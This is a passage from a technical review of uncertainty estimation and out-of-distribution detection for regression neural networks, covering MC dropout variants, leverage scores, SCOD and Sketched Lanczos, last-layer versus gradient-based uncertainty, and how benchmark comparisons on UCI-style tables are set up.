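With two hidden layers, some set of weights can produce almost any pattern of predictions and variances. Training may not find those weights, though, and Foong and colleagues observed similar failures in deeper networks. If dropout is applied to the inputs, a network of any depth can't, even in theory, have small variance at two points whose predictions differ greatly.

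### Learning the drop rate

Engineers usually choose the drop rate by trying several values. In *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026), accuracy peaked at rates between 8% and 18%, and the final network used 12.5%. However, accuracy on familiar data doesn't measure how well a network detects out-of-distribution inputs. *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* adds that the best rate can differ by layer, dataset and amount of data.

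*Concrete Dropout* (Gal, Hron and Kendall, 2017) has the network learn the dropout rate. Training adjusts a setting by measuring how a small change in it affects the loss, which does not work when units are either on or off. The method therefore replaces the on-off switch with a random number that is usually close to 0 or 1 and changes smoothly with the rate. It also adds a term to the loss that pushes each rate towards 0.5. This term has less weight as the number of training examples grows, so the rates fall with more data.

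Gal and colleagues tested this on points from a noisy straight line. With ten points, the learned dropout rates were close to 0.5. With 10,000 points, they were between 0.2 and 0.4, and the epistemic uncertainty was lower. This partly answers Osband and colleagues' objection about duplicated data, although they note that the method doesn't guarantee how close it comes to exact Bayesian inference.

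The benefit of learning the dropout rate is less clear for a detector, because a layer uses the same rate for every input. In the last-layer formula with fixed weights, raising p from 0.1 to 0.2 multiplies every variance by 2.25, so the same inputs exceed a percentile threshold. The scale of dropout uncertainty can also vary between datasets, which *Bayesian Learning in Structural Dynamics* (2025) lists as a weakness, but this matters little for detection for the same reason. A learned rate can change the ranking of inputs only by changing the trained weights or the balance of noise between layers.

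Gal and colleagues measured log-likelihood (NLL with its sign reversed, so higher is better) on nine UCI datasets. After a final adjustment of the noise estimate, Concrete Dropout beat hand-tuned dropout on four datasets and did worse on five, one of them by only 0.01. The dropout rate for the input layer fell almost to zero on every UCI dataset, which fits Foong and colleagues' finding that dropout on the inputs restricts the variance.

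### Switching dropout on after training

An engineer may want to add dropout to a trained network only at prediction time, to avoid retraining. The last-layer formula still applies, but the explanation for low scores on familiar inputs no longer holds, because training never penalised the variance. Suppose two units have weights of 10 and −9, and both have activations of 1 for a familiar building. Their contributions almost cancel, leaving a prediction of 1, but with p = 0.1 the variance is 0.1/0.9 × (100 + 81), or about 20. Gal and Ghahramani's Bayesian argument doesn't cover this use either, since it applies to networks trained with dropout.

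In *Dropout Strikes Back*, Tsymbalov, Fedyanin and Panov (2020) put dropout before the last layer of ResNet-18, a ready-made image classifier whose standard version has none. They used dropout to test whether the classifier was more accurate on images with low uncertainty, so the experiment does not show how well dropout added after training would detect OOD inputs in regression.

### Choosing masks for diversity

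Tsymbalov and colleagues mainly proposed measuring the correlations between units and choosing dropout masks that keep dissimilar ones. Many units in a trained network respond to inputs in nearly the same way, so random masks often keep several near-duplicates. On a UCI dataset about ship propulsion, ordinary MC dropout needed more than 100 passes before its log-likelihood settled.

The simplest version of this dropout method uses leverage scores to decide how often to keep each unit. A unit with many near-duplicates has low leverage, so the method keeps it less often. The leverage scores here are for units, not for inputs as in OOD detection. The warning score for an input is still the variance of the predictions.

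The other versions use a determinantal point process (DPP), which makes the probability of keeping a set of units on proportional to the determinant of their correlation matrix. For two units with correlation r, the determinant is 1 − r², so a pair with a correlation of 0.9 is about a fifth as likely to be kept as an uncorrelated pair. A variant called k-DPP also fixes the number of units that stay on.

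DPP masks add some information about the data directly to the score. When one of two similar units is on, the other tends to be off. If both push the prediction in the same direction, their noise partly cancels. An unfamiliar input that activates only one of them loses this cancellation, so its variance can rise even if its activations are no larger than usual.

On six UCI regression datasets with familiar test rows, DPP or k-DPP always had the best log-likelihood, and leverage-based masks did worse than random ones. To test OOD detection, Tsymbalov and colleagues split each dataset at the median of a randomly chosen feature, trained on one half and treated the other as OOD. They set thresholds at percentiles of the training rows' scores. The table gives the average percentage of OOD rows flagged, using 100 passes.

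| Dataset | Percentile | Random masks | Leverage masks | DPP | k-DPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete strength | 80th | 55.0 | 61.3 | 70.4 | 71.9 |
| Concrete strength | 90th | 46.0 | 52.9 | 59.6 | 60.8 |
| Concrete strength | 95th | 40.6 | 46.5 | 52.1 | 51.8 |
| Boston housing | 80th | 49.6 | 68.1 | 69.2 | 83.1 |
| Boston housing | 90th | 36.9 | 53.6 | 59.6 | 63.7 |
| Boston housing | 95th | 28.2 | 40.7 | 53.5 | 50.9 |
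| Red wine | 80th | 50.4 | 53.1 | 73.5 | 60.9 |
| Red wine | 90th | 36.6 | 39.1 | 61.8 | 45.0 |
| Red wine | 95th | 27.3 | 30.1 | 51.0 | 34.7 |

Random masks came last in every row, and both DPP methods always beat leverage masks. But the experiment used only five splits, and the reported spread around each average was 22 to 36 percentage points. Tsymbalov and colleagues advise treating the numbers with caution. The thresholds also came from training rows, whose scores tend to be too low, so some rows may have been flagged simply because they were not in the training set.

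### When the passes barely differ

Jabbary and Ghanavati (2026), in *NeuroForge*, found that MC dropout produced almost no useful variation in their networks, which predict the airflow around wing sections. To make error margins for the predicted pressure, they multiplied each method's standard deviation by a constant. They chose the constant on 100 cases so that the margins would cover 90% of the errors, then checked the margins on another 100 cases.

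| Method | Multiplier | Coverage | Average calibration error | Margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC dropout, p = 0.05 | About 1.6 billion | 90.2% | 0.31 | Nearly constant |
| Ensemble of five networks | 2.35 | 91.5% | 0.074 | Varied with the input |

Both methods reached the coverage target, but MC dropout's margins were nearly the same width for all inputs. Its passes gave such similar predictions that their standard deviation needed a very large multiplier to reach the target. A score this close to constant is of little use for separating familiar from unfamiliar inputs, although the comparison tested only familiar kinds of input.

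The result doesn't hold for every network. Jabbary and Ghanavati used a weaker network with the same drop rate, calibrated dropout margins on familiar cases, and applied them to flow conditions and wing angles outside the training range. The margins still covered 90% to 94% of the errors. Jabbary and Ghanavati attribute this to an increase in dropout's standard deviation on the shifted cases.

In Tsymbalov and colleagues' UCI tests, MC dropout usually had a better log-likelihood than ensembles of five networks without dropout at prediction time. The networks had no output for the noise, so the variation between predictions had to account for all of the error. A drop rate of 0.5 may simply have produced wider error margins than the ensembles did, which would improve the log-likelihood without making dropout better at detecting out-of-distribution inputs.

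### The cost of a prediction

MC dropout requires training and storing only one network, but each prediction takes T passes. An ensemble of five needs five passes, so MC dropout with 100 passes takes about 20 times as much computation per prediction if the networks are the same size. Gal and Ghahramani point out that the passes can run at the same time, which reduces the wait but not the computation. In Jabbary and Ghanavati's airflow ensemble, predicting with five networks took 4.86 times as long as with one.

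Using fewer passes makes the score noisier, just as training fewer networks does for an ensemble. If the outputs follow a bell curve, as assumed for ensembles, a standard deviation from 100 passes is typically off by about 7%. Running more passes reduces this error without further training, which an ensemble would need.

If dropout acts only on the last hidden layer, the computer can run the earlier layers once and calculate the variance from the formula, without sampling. Postels and colleagues' approximation also avoids sampling when dropout acts on several layers. On the Boston housing data, it took 0.06 seconds, compared with 3.47 for sampling, but its log-likelihood was slightly worse (−2.65 compared with −2.55).

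## What is a leverage score, and how is one computed for a neural network?

Leverage directly measures how far an input's features lie from those of the training data, while ensembles and dropout measure how much predictions vary. Leverage comes from linear regression, where statisticians use it to find examples with unusual features.

### Leverage in linear regression

A linear regression predicts an outcome as a weighted sum of features plus a constant, the intercept. Write the training data as a matrix X, with one row per example and one column per feature, including a column of ones for the intercept. Collect the known answers in a list y. The weights with the smallest total squared error are (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, where ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns and ⁻¹ inverts it. Multiplying X by these weights gives the fitted values:

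ŷ = Hy, where H = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ.

Statisticians call H the hat matrix because multiplying y by H gives the fitted values, written ŷ and read "y-hat". The numbers on its diagonal are the leverages of the training examples. If an example has a leverage of 0.6, raising its known answer by 1 raises its fitted value by 0.6. Training leverages lie between 0 and 1 and add up to the number of weights, including the intercept. A model with 10 weights and 1,000 training examples therefore has an average leverage of 0.01.

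For any input x, the leverage is

h(x) = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x,

which can exceed 1 if x is not a training example. Take a model with an intercept and one feature, trained at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. XᵀX then has 5 (the number of examples) and 10 (the sum of the squared feature values) on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so h(x) = 1/5 + x²/10. The five training leverages are 0.6, 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, which add up to 2, the number of weights.

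Leverage also determines how accurate a prediction can be. Suppose the outcomes follow a straight line plus independent noise with variance σ². Different noise would have produced a different fitted line, so the prediction at x has variance σ²h(x). A new outcome at x has its own noise, so its difference from the prediction has variance σ²(1 + h(x)).

| x | Leverage as a new input | Standard deviation of the error | Leverage if added to the training data |
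|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 1.10σ | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1.26σ | 0.38 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 1.67σ | 0.64 |
| 6 | 3.8 | 2.19σ | 0.79 |

The last column is h/(1 + h). Adding a training example at x = 6 would move the line's prediction there 79% of the way to the new answer, compared with 17% for an example at x = 0. The same formula gives an input's leverage once it belongs to the training data. This is always lower than its leverage beforehand, so training examples make a poor basis for a threshold.

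With an intercept and n training examples, leverage is 1/n + D²/(n − 1), where D is the Mahalanobis distance from the training mean. This distance is scaled by the data's spread and accounts for correlations between features. In the example, the training values have a variance of 2.5, so D² at x = 6 is 36/2.5 = 14.4, and the leverage is 0.2 + 14.4/4 = 3.8.

Because leverage accounts for correlations between inputs, it can catch unusual combinations that a range check misses. Suppose compactness and surface area, each rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, have a correlation of −0.9. A compact building with a small surface, at (2, −2), has a D² of 4.2. A building at (2, 2) has a D² of 80, although its individual values are just as far from the mean.

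### Holes in the data, and the missing outcomes

Leverage can be lowest where there are no training data. For a straight line fitted to points at x = −3, −2, 2 and 3, the leverage at x is 1/4 + x²/26. This gives 0.60 at x = 3, 0.40 at x = 2 and 0.25 at x = 0, in the middle of the gap. The low value is correct if the true relationship is a straight line, because the points on both sides fix its height at the centre very well. But if the true relationship bends within the gap, the prediction there could be badly wrong despite the low leverage.

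Leverage depends on the choice of features. Adding x² as a feature lets the model fit a curve, and the leverages become 0.85 at x = 3, 0.65 at x = 2 and 1.94 at x = 0. The point in the gap, x = 0, now has the highest leverage of the three because the training points hardly constrain how far a curve rises or falls between the two clusters.

Leverage also doesn't depend on the known outcomes, because y does not appear in the formula. Two datasets with the same features have the same leverages even if the outcome varies smoothly in one and erratically in the other. A feature that has no effect on the outcome counts as much as any other, so leverage also flags inputs that are unfamiliar only in such features. Lu and Ishwaran would ignore that harmless kind of unfamiliarity.

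### Using leverage to set error margins

*Leverage-Weighted Conformal Prediction* uses leverage to set the width of error margins. Ordinary split conformal prediction takes a high percentile, such as the 90th, of the absolute errors on held-out examples and uses it as the margin around every new prediction. With a small correction for the number of held-out examples, the margins contain at least 90% of new outcomes on average, as long as the new examples come from the same source as the held-out ones. But because the width never changes, the margin is too wide for some predictions and too narrow for others.

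The leverage-weighted method divides each held-out error by √(1 + h), takes the percentile of the results, and multiplies it by √(1 + h) for the new input. In the five-point example, the margin at x = 6 is 1.7 times as wide as at x = 2. The overall 90% guarantee holds whatever the pattern of noise, but the weighting makes coverage more even across inputs only if the noise varies with leverage. If leverage explains three quarters of the variation in noise variance, the unevenness falls to about half or less.

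The guarantee doesn't cover OOD inputs, because they come from a different source. A wide margin at x = 6 is a useful warning, but it may still be too narrow.

### Three sets of features for a network

The leverage formula works with any list of numbers that describes an input. For a neural network, there are three obvious choices.

The engineer can put the **raw input features** into X and ignore the network. This takes little compute, but every network trained on the same table gets the same scores, and an input that falls in a gap in the training data can still get a low score.

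**Last-layer activations.** The output layer of a regression network is a linear regression on the activations of the last hidden layer, so leverage applies to it directly. For the heating-load problem, the procedure has five steps.

1. Train one network in the usual way.
2. Run every training building through it and record the activations of the last hidden layer, plus a 1 for the intercept. These lists are the rows of a matrix Φ.
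3. Compute ΦᵀΦ, add a small constant λ to each number on its diagonal, and invert the result.
4. Run the new building through the network to get its own list, φ, and compute φᵀ(ΦᵀΦ + λI)⁻¹φ, where I is the matrix with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.
5. Flag the building if this score exceeds a threshold set on held-out buildings.

With 100 units in the last hidden layer, the matrix to invert is only 101 by 101. Each later prediction needs one pass through one network and a small multiplication. The activations are curved functions of the inputs, so last-layer leverage can be high inside a hole, as it was after adding x², but this depends on what the network learned. The known answers now affect leverage indirectly, because training adjusts the activations to predict them.

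A leverage score can also be computed from the network's gradient, which lists how fast the prediction changes as each weight changes. Backpropagation, the same procedure used in training, computes these derivatives. The derivative for an output weight is the activation that the weight multiplies, so the gradient contains the last-layer activations plus many more numbers for the earlier layers. Gradient leverage is high when the prediction depends on a combination of weights that the training examples barely constrain.

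### Ridge leverage and its Bayesian meaning

Leverage computed with the constant λ is called ridge leverage, after ridge regression, which penalises large weights. Gradient leverage needs λ because a network often has more weights than training examples. ΦᵀΦ then has no inverse, because the training examples' feature vectors have no component in some directions of the feature space.

Suppose the squared components of the training features along one direction add up to s. To get that direction's contribution to a new input's leverage, the input's squared component along it is divided by s + λ. If λ is 1, the divisor is 100 for a direction common in the training data (s = 99) and 1 for a direction absent from it (s = 0). A component of the same size therefore adds 100 times as much leverage in the absent direction.

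Multiplied by the noise variance, ridge leverage is the epistemic variance of a Bayesian linear model. The derivation is short.

1. Assume that the outcome is φᵀw plus noise of variance σ². Before training, each weight in w has a bell-curve prior with mean 0 and variance τ².
2. After training, the covariance matrix of the weights, which gives their variances and how they vary together, is (ΦᵀΦ/σ² + I/τ²)⁻¹. This equals σ²(ΦᵀΦ + λI)⁻¹ with λ = σ²/τ².
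3. The variance of the prediction φᵀw is therefore σ²φᵀ(ΦᵀΦ + λI)⁻¹φ, or σ² times the ridge leverage.

A network's prediction is nearly linear in its weights for small changes to them. Moving from the trained weights θ̂ to slightly different weights θ changes the prediction by about φᵀ(θ − θ̂), where φ is the gradient of the prediction with respect to the weights at θ̂. Treating this formula as exact and applying the three steps gives the linearised Laplace approximation. Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2026) note in *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features* that a Gaussian process built on the gradient features gives the same variance. Using only the last-layer activations as φ gives a Bayesian last layer.

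Ridge leverage is also related to ensemble disagreement. As λ shrinks to zero, λ times the ridge leverage approaches the squared length of the part of φ outside the span of the training features. In Young's noise-free linear models, the same squared length determined how much the ensemble members disagreed.

Tailor, Correia and colleagues (2025) warn in *Approximating Full Conformal Prediction for Neural Network Regression with Gauss-Newton Influence* that Laplace error margins can have the wrong width when the model doesn't suit the data. They instead use gradient leverage to estimate how the network would change if it were retrained with the new input and a possible answer for it. As in the straight-line example, the prediction moves h/(1 + h) of the way to that answer. This lets them build conformal margins without holding out data or retraining the network for every possible answer.

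Nodet and George (2026), in *Tracing sources of epistemic uncertainty in deep learning predictions*, derive a different variance for the same linearised network, which measures how much the prediction would vary if the training inputs stayed the same but the noise in the answers changed. The factor for each direction is then s/(s + λ)² instead of 1/(s + λ). With λ = 1, the two factors are almost equal at s = 100 (0.0098 and 0.0099), but at s = 0 Nodet and George's factor is 0 and the Bayesian one is 1. Noise in the training answers can't change the prediction along a direction that the training data lack, so their formula gives zero uncertainty there. The Bayesian form is therefore the safer warning score for a network with many more weights than training examples.

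Nodet and George also propose a version that uses the known answers. It weights each training example by the square of e/(1 − h), where e is the network's error on the example and h is the example's leverage. In linear regression, this ratio is close to the error the model would make on the example if it had not trained on it. On Californian housing data, this version picked out districts where prices were noisy, while the version without the errors picked out districts far from the training data, which is what an OOD detector needs to do.

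### Prediction rigidity in atomistic modelling

Researchers in chemistry and materials science train networks to predict the energy of an arrangement of atoms, which would otherwise require a slow calculation. Some of them derive last-layer leverage differently, from what they call prediction rigidity.

Prediction rigidity measures how much worse a model fits its training data when we force its prediction for one input to change by a small amount ε and readjust the weights to fit the data as well as possible. In linear regression, the total squared error rises by ε²/h(x), so rigidity is the inverse of leverage. In the five-point example, moving the line by 1 at x = 0 adds 5 to the squared error, because the best way to do it is to shift the whole line by 1, which adds an average of 1 per point. The prediction at x = 6 is much less rigid. Moving it by 1 adds only 0.26, because a slight tilt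 is enough. Last-layer prediction rigidity is the same calculation on the last-layer activations.

In their review *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling*, Grasselli, Chong and colleagues (2025) give the resulting variance as α² times the ridge leverage. They set α² to the average ratio of squared error to uncalibrated variance on validation data. They report that α² is crucial for realistic error margins, whereas changing λ by several orders of magnitude makes little difference. A warning score doesn't need α², because α² only changes the score's scale.

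Grasselli and colleagues recommend plotting the predicted variances against the actual squared errors on logarithmic scales. A poor match in slope or shape, which α² can't correct, suggests that the formula doesn't suit the network. They say this can happen when a network has only a few units per layer. The formula also assumes that the network outputs the last layer's weighted sum unchanged.

### Making gradient leverage affordable

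Gradient leverage requires a matrix with one row and one column per weight, or about 125 trillion numbers for a network with 11.2 million weights. Sharma, Azizan and Pavone (2021) introduced SCOD in *Sketching Curvature for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks*. SCOD approximates the score without building the matrix. For a regression network with one output and constant noise, the exact score that SCOD approximates is proportional to ridge leverage on the gradients.

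Sharma and colleagues rewrite the score as a subtraction. They start with the squared length of the new input's gradient and subtract most of the part that lies along directions common among the training gradients, which leaves the unfamiliar part. Usually only a few directions have a large s, so they keep the k most important. Omitting the rest can only make the score too high, which they consider the safer error.

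To find those k directions, Sharma and colleagues use sketching, which compresses a large matrix by multiplying it by random matrices. The sketch of a sum is the sum of the sketches, so they can process one training example at a time and add up the results. A sketch with 6k + 4 rows is enough to recover k directions with a small error. For a network with 11,401 weights, they used k = 100 and 604 rows.

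They tested SCOD on three regression problems:

- **Wine:** The network predicted the quality of red wines from their chemistry, and white wines were the OOD inputs.
- **Rotated digits:** The network estimated the angle of a handwritten 2. The OOD inputs were other digits and angles outside the training range.
- **Taxiing aircraft:** The network estimated an aircraft's position and heading on a runway from simulated camera images. It trained on clear mornings, and the OOD images showed cloud or later times of day.

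The table gives the AUROCs. The deep ensembles had five networks. KFAC Laplace is a Laplace approximation that ignores correlations between layers and samples many sets of weights. Local Ensembles scores the part of the gradient outside the directions in which the training loss curves most.

| Test | SCOD, all layers | SCOD, last few layers | Deep ensemble | KFAC Laplace | Local Ensembles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
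| Wine | 0.966 | 0.963 | 0.870 | 0.945 | 0.933 |
| Rotated digits | 0.909 | 0.952 | 0.788 | 0.779 | 0.677 |
| Taxiing aircraft | 0.995 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.842 |

SCOD clearly beat the ensemble on wine and rotated digits and roughly matched it on the aircraft images. It was also faster, taking 18 milliseconds per aircraft image, compared with 31 for the ensemble and 107 for KFAC Laplace. Sharma and colleagues estimated their error margins by resampling, which would not show how much the results vary between training runs. They did not include Monte Carlo dropout in the comparison.

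SCOD still has to store k directions, each with as many numbers as the network has weights. *Sketched Lanczos uncertainty score* (Miani, Beretta and Hauberg, 2024) compresses these directions. The Lanczos algorithm finds important directions one at a time and needs to keep only the last few in memory. Rounding errors gradually make the directions less perpendicular to each other, so programmers usually store every direction in full to correct this. Miani and colleagues proved that compressing each direction as soon as it is found, and correcting the angles afterwards, adds only a small error.

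For a network with 4 million weights, storing 20 full directions takes 80 million numbers. Compressing each direction to 10,000 numbers reduces this to 200,000, plus about 4 million for the random signs used in the compression. The compressed length needed for a given accuracy grows only with the logarithm of the number of weights, so large networks save the most.

Miani and colleagues tested the method on images, allowing every method in the comparison enough memory for three copies of the network's weights. These are four of the AUROCs.

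| Familiar images | OOD images | Weights | Sketched Lanczos | SCOD | Linearised Laplace | Local Ensembles | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Clothing | 15,000 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.94 |
| Clothing | Digits | 40,000 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Animals and vehicles | House numbers | 200,000 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Faces | Food | 4 million | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.88 |

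Sketched Lanczos did best on the three larger networks, where the tight memory limit gave it an advantage. On the smallest network, all four gradient scores did much worse than guessing because they usually gave familiar digits higher scores than clothing. The ensemble and a Laplace approximation that ignored all correlations between weights both scored 0.94 on that network. Another baseline, SWAG, which samples weights from the path taken during training, scored 0.29.

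One possible cause is the length of the gradients. The score is at most a constant times the squared length of the input's gradient. An unfamiliar image therefore gets a low score if its prediction hardly depends on the weights, even if its gradient points in an unusual direction.

Sketched Lanczos also ran on a network with 200 million weights, for which SCOD and deep ensembles were too computationally demanding. Its AUROC ranged from 0.37 to 0.83, depending on which of eight categories of photograph left out of training it was tested on.

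### Is the last layer enough?

Last-layer leverage doesn't need most of these techniques, but researchers disagree about whether it leaves out important uncertainty. Grasselli and colleagues accept it as a well-justified approximation for atomistic models. In *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?*, Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2026) argue that it works about as well as using every layer. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues argue that it underestimates epistemic uncertainty because it treats the earlier layers as known exactly.

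In a theoretical analysis, Wilson and colleagues compared how probable the training data are under two Bayesian models, one using last-layer features and the other using gradient features. They studied networks with random, untrained weights, in the limit where the layer widths and the dataset grow together. The gradient features had an advantage only when training examples far outnumbered the units in a layer. This is common with tabular data, but in their experiments the advantage disappeared once the network was trained.

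The last-layer version had the better average NLL on seven of nine UCI regression datasets, though many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. On a classification task with GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, the last-layer version took 16 minutes and 21 gigabytes of memory. The full version took about two and a half hours and 71 gigabytes, and was not clearly better at identifying wrong answers. The UCI results measure the quality of predictions and error margins, not OOD detection, but Wilson and colleagues also tested OOD detection on image classifiers and found that the two versions performed about equally.

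Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues have more direct evidence from regression. They trained networks on red wines and tested whether they could detect white ones. Using the last-layer variance gave an AUROC of 0.88, and their own method, Rich-BLL, reached 0.96. Rich-BLL also improved NLL on all five UCI datasets they tried, for example from 3.39 to 3.10 on concrete strength. For a classifier of animals and vehicles, it raised the AUROC from 0.88 to 0.91 for detecting house numbers and from 0.62 to 0.65 for detecting similar photographs of other objects.

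Rich-BLL estimates the earlier layers' gradients from the last-layer activations. It fits a matrix A so that, on the training data, Aφ is as close as possible to those gradients, where φ is the list of activations. The variance is then proportional to

φᵀ(ΦᵀΦ + λ(I + AᵀA)⁻¹)⁻¹φ.

The only change from last-layer leverage is that (I + AᵀA)⁻¹ replaces I. This weakens the ridge penalty along directions where the activations are associated with large gradients in the earlier layers. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues prove that the variance is therefore never lower than that of a plain Bayesian last layer. Higher variances alone don't improve detection, so the improvement on wine must come from changes in how the scores are ordered.

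Rich-BLL computes this better order from the same activations as plain last-layer leverage, so the last layer of the wine networks did contain the information needed to recognise most white wines, but leverage with the standard ridge penalty didn't use it well. This partly reconciles the two sides. Wilson and colleagues may be right that the last layer usually contains enough information, and Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues show that the usual way of turning it into a variance can be improved. But the main comparisons by Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues don't include leverage on the full gradients, so they don't show how close Rich-BLL comes to it.

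Sharma and colleagues' results also suggest that a detector rarely needs every layer. Using only the last few layers barely reduced detection on wine and improved it on rotated digits. These tests used at least two layers, so they don't show that the last layer alone is enough. In a further test on an image classifier, the best number of layers depended on the OOD data. The final layer alone was best for categories that the network had learned but were missing from the data used to compute the score. An intermediate number of layers was best for house numbers and for photographs from another collection. Using all layers may do worse partly because a sketch of fixed size approximates a larger set of weights less accurately, which would be a problem with the approximation rather than with the gradients.

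### Different inputs with the same activations

Two inputs have the same last-layer leverage if the network maps them to the same activations. In a very small example, the network takes two features, x₁ and x₂, and has one hidden unit. The unit's activation is a = x₁ + x₂ when the sum is positive, and the network predicts 2a. The training inputs are (1, 1) and (2, 2), with activations of 2 and 4.

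The input (5, −3) is far from both training inputs, but it has the same activation (2) and prediction (4) as the familiar input (1, 1). With λ = 1 and no intercept, both inputs have a last-layer leverage of 2²/(2² + 4² + 1) = 0.19.

The derivative for the output weight is a, and the derivatives for the two input weights are 2x₁ and 2x₂. The gradient is therefore (2, 2, 2) for the familiar input but (2, 10, −6) for the unfamiliar one. Both training gradients point along (1, 1, 1), so most of the unfamiliar input's gradient lies in directions that the training gradients don't cover.

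| Input | Activation | Prediction | Last-layer leverage | Gradient leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 4 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| (5, −3) | 2 | 4 | 0.19 | 128.2 |

The network gives both inputs equal weight, but x₁ and x₂ were always equal in the training data, so weights of 1.5 and 0.5 would have fitted just as well. For the input (5, −3), those weights would have given 12 instead of 4. Unlike last-layer leverage, gradient leverage can account for these alternative weights.

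Rich-BLL doesn't solve this problem, because it also gives the same score to inputs with the same activations. Dropout on the last hidden layer and an ensemble of output heads don't solve it either. Gradient leverage might therefore have an advantage on networks like Yu and colleagues' materials models, whose last layers often carried little information about whether an input was OOD.

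## How is a comparison across regression datasets run?

To compare scores, researchers compute each one on the same familiar inputs and the same inputs they have chosen as OOD. The experiment on the energy table, which uses one building shape as the OOD inputs, has seven steps.

1. Set aside all the buildings of one shape. The table has 64 of each shape, so 704 remain.
2. Split the 704 at random into training, validation and test rows, for example 80%, 10% and 10%.
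3. Standardise each feature by subtracting its training mean and dividing by its training standard deviation. Use the same two numbers for all other rows.
4. Train the networks, using the validation rows to choose settings such as the drop rate.
5. Compute every score for the validation, test and OOD rows.
6. Set each threshold at a percentile of the validation scores. Measure the false-alarm rate on the test rows, the detection rate on the 64 OOD rows, and the AUROC on both together.
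7. Repeat with new starting weights, new random splits and each of the other 11 shapes.

Step 3 uses only training rows because the OOD rows would distort the scale. Suppose a feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across 90 training rows, and equals 10 in all 10 OOD rows. Including the OOD rows raises the mean to 1 and the standard deviation to 3.1. The OOD values are then scaled to 2.9 instead of 10, and the standard deviation of the training rows shrinks to 0.32. Ordinary leverage on the raw features stays the same, because it already adjusts for the training spread. But networks with small random starting weights react less to a compressed feature, so the members of an ensemble may disagree less. Including the OOD rows could therefore favour one method over another.

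In step 7, the repeats with new starting weights show how much the result depends on chance in training, and the repeats with new shapes show how much it depends on the kind of OOD input. Differences in the kind of OOD input may explain much of the wide spread between splits in Tsymbalov and colleagues' UCI tests, where each split could use a different feature to choose which half of the table to withhold.

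### What has to be equal

If each method uses its own network, a better score may only reflect a better network. One solution is to train five networks with dropout and use them for all three methods. The ensemble score comes from comparing the five networks' predictions with dropout off. The MC dropout score comes from running one of the networks repeatedly with dropout on, and last-layer leverage is computed from the same network's activations. All three scores then share an architecture and training data, and the individual networks are about equally accurate. However, a drop rate that suits MC dropout may not suit the ensemble.

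The comparison also depends on the number of ensemble members and MC dropout passes. If the two numbers are equal, the ensemble still requires more training, but giving MC dropout extra passes makes its predictions slower. Neither choice is fair in every respect, so researchers should report the compute each method used along with the results.

Every method should also get the same tuning effort, using only familiar data. Pequignot and colleagues trained one of their own methods to give varied predictions on random points in a box around the data, then tested all the methods on points from the same box. That method separated these points from real rows most clearly, but the standard methods had no such training.

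Tuning on familiar data is fair, but it may not find good settings for unfamiliar inputs. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tuned 12 methods this way on seven tabular engineering datasets. Improvements on validation rows predicted improvements under mild shifts but were almost unrelated to performance under severe ones (rank correlation 0.04).

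### Where the OOD inputs come from

Pequignot and colleagues' **random points** are the easiest OOD inputs to make. For each of nine UCI tables, they drew every feature independently and uniformly between its lowest and highest values. A range check can't catch any of these points, so they test whether a score detects unfamiliar combinations of feature values. But many of the combinations are impossible, and a detector that catches them may still miss a realistic input, such as a new building. Other points may land close to real rows and still count as OOD. The points also have no known outcomes, so researchers can't check the predictions for them.

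**Perturbed rows** are familiar rows with added noise or one altered feature. They imitate a faulty sensor, and researchers can control the size of the change. However, independent noise breaks the correlations between features, which makes the rows easier to detect with leverage. For two standardised features with a correlation of −0.9, noise with a standard deviation of 1 raises each feature's standard deviation only from 1 to 1.4, but it raises the average squared Mahalanobis distance from 2 to about 12.5. The original outcome may also be wrong for the altered row. For example, a building's original heating load is still correct if the altered glazing area represents a typing error, but not if it represents a building that really has more glazing.

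Researchers can also withhold a slice of the same table, which gives realistic test rows with known outcomes. Foong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, introduced "gap splits" because random splits of the UCI tables don't test how a model handles gaps in its training data. For each feature, they sort the table by that feature and withhold the middle third, so a table with eight features gives eight splits.

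The difficulty of the test varies by dataset. On the power plant, protein and wine datasets, an ordinary network with a constant noise estimate was competitive with Bayesian methods. On the energy and naval propulsion datasets, its log-likelihood was dozens or hundreds of units worse than the linearised Laplace approximation's. *Uncertainty Calibration in Bayesian Neural Networks via Distance-Aware Priors* (2022) attributes the failure on the naval dataset to large differences between the training and test sets.

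Holding out the middle third of the rows, sorted by one feature, doesn't always leave a gap in that feature's values. The energy table, for example, has only two building heights, with 384 buildings of each. The middle third by height contains 128 buildings of each height, and the training rows still include both. A model also need not become less certain across a gap in a feature that doesn't help predict the outcome, so *Uncertainty-Aware (UNA) Bases for Deep Bayesian Regression Using Multi-Headed Auxiliary Networks* (2020) uses only features that correlate strongly with the outcome, such as the cement content of concrete.

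The position of the withheld slice can favour one score over another. Leverage on the raw features can be lowest in the middle of the data, so withholding a central slice is a hard test for it. Blørstad and colleagues withheld the highest and lowest values, which is a much easier test for leverage.

Pooling results across datasets can hide how a method's performance varies between them. In *Robust uncertainty estimates with out-of-distribution pseudo-inputs training*, Segonne, Zainchkovskyy and Hauberg (2022) compared methods including deep ensembles and MC dropout on the original UCI datasets and on gap versions of them. Their main table counts each method's wins across all 24 datasets, so it doesn't show which methods did best on the gap versions.

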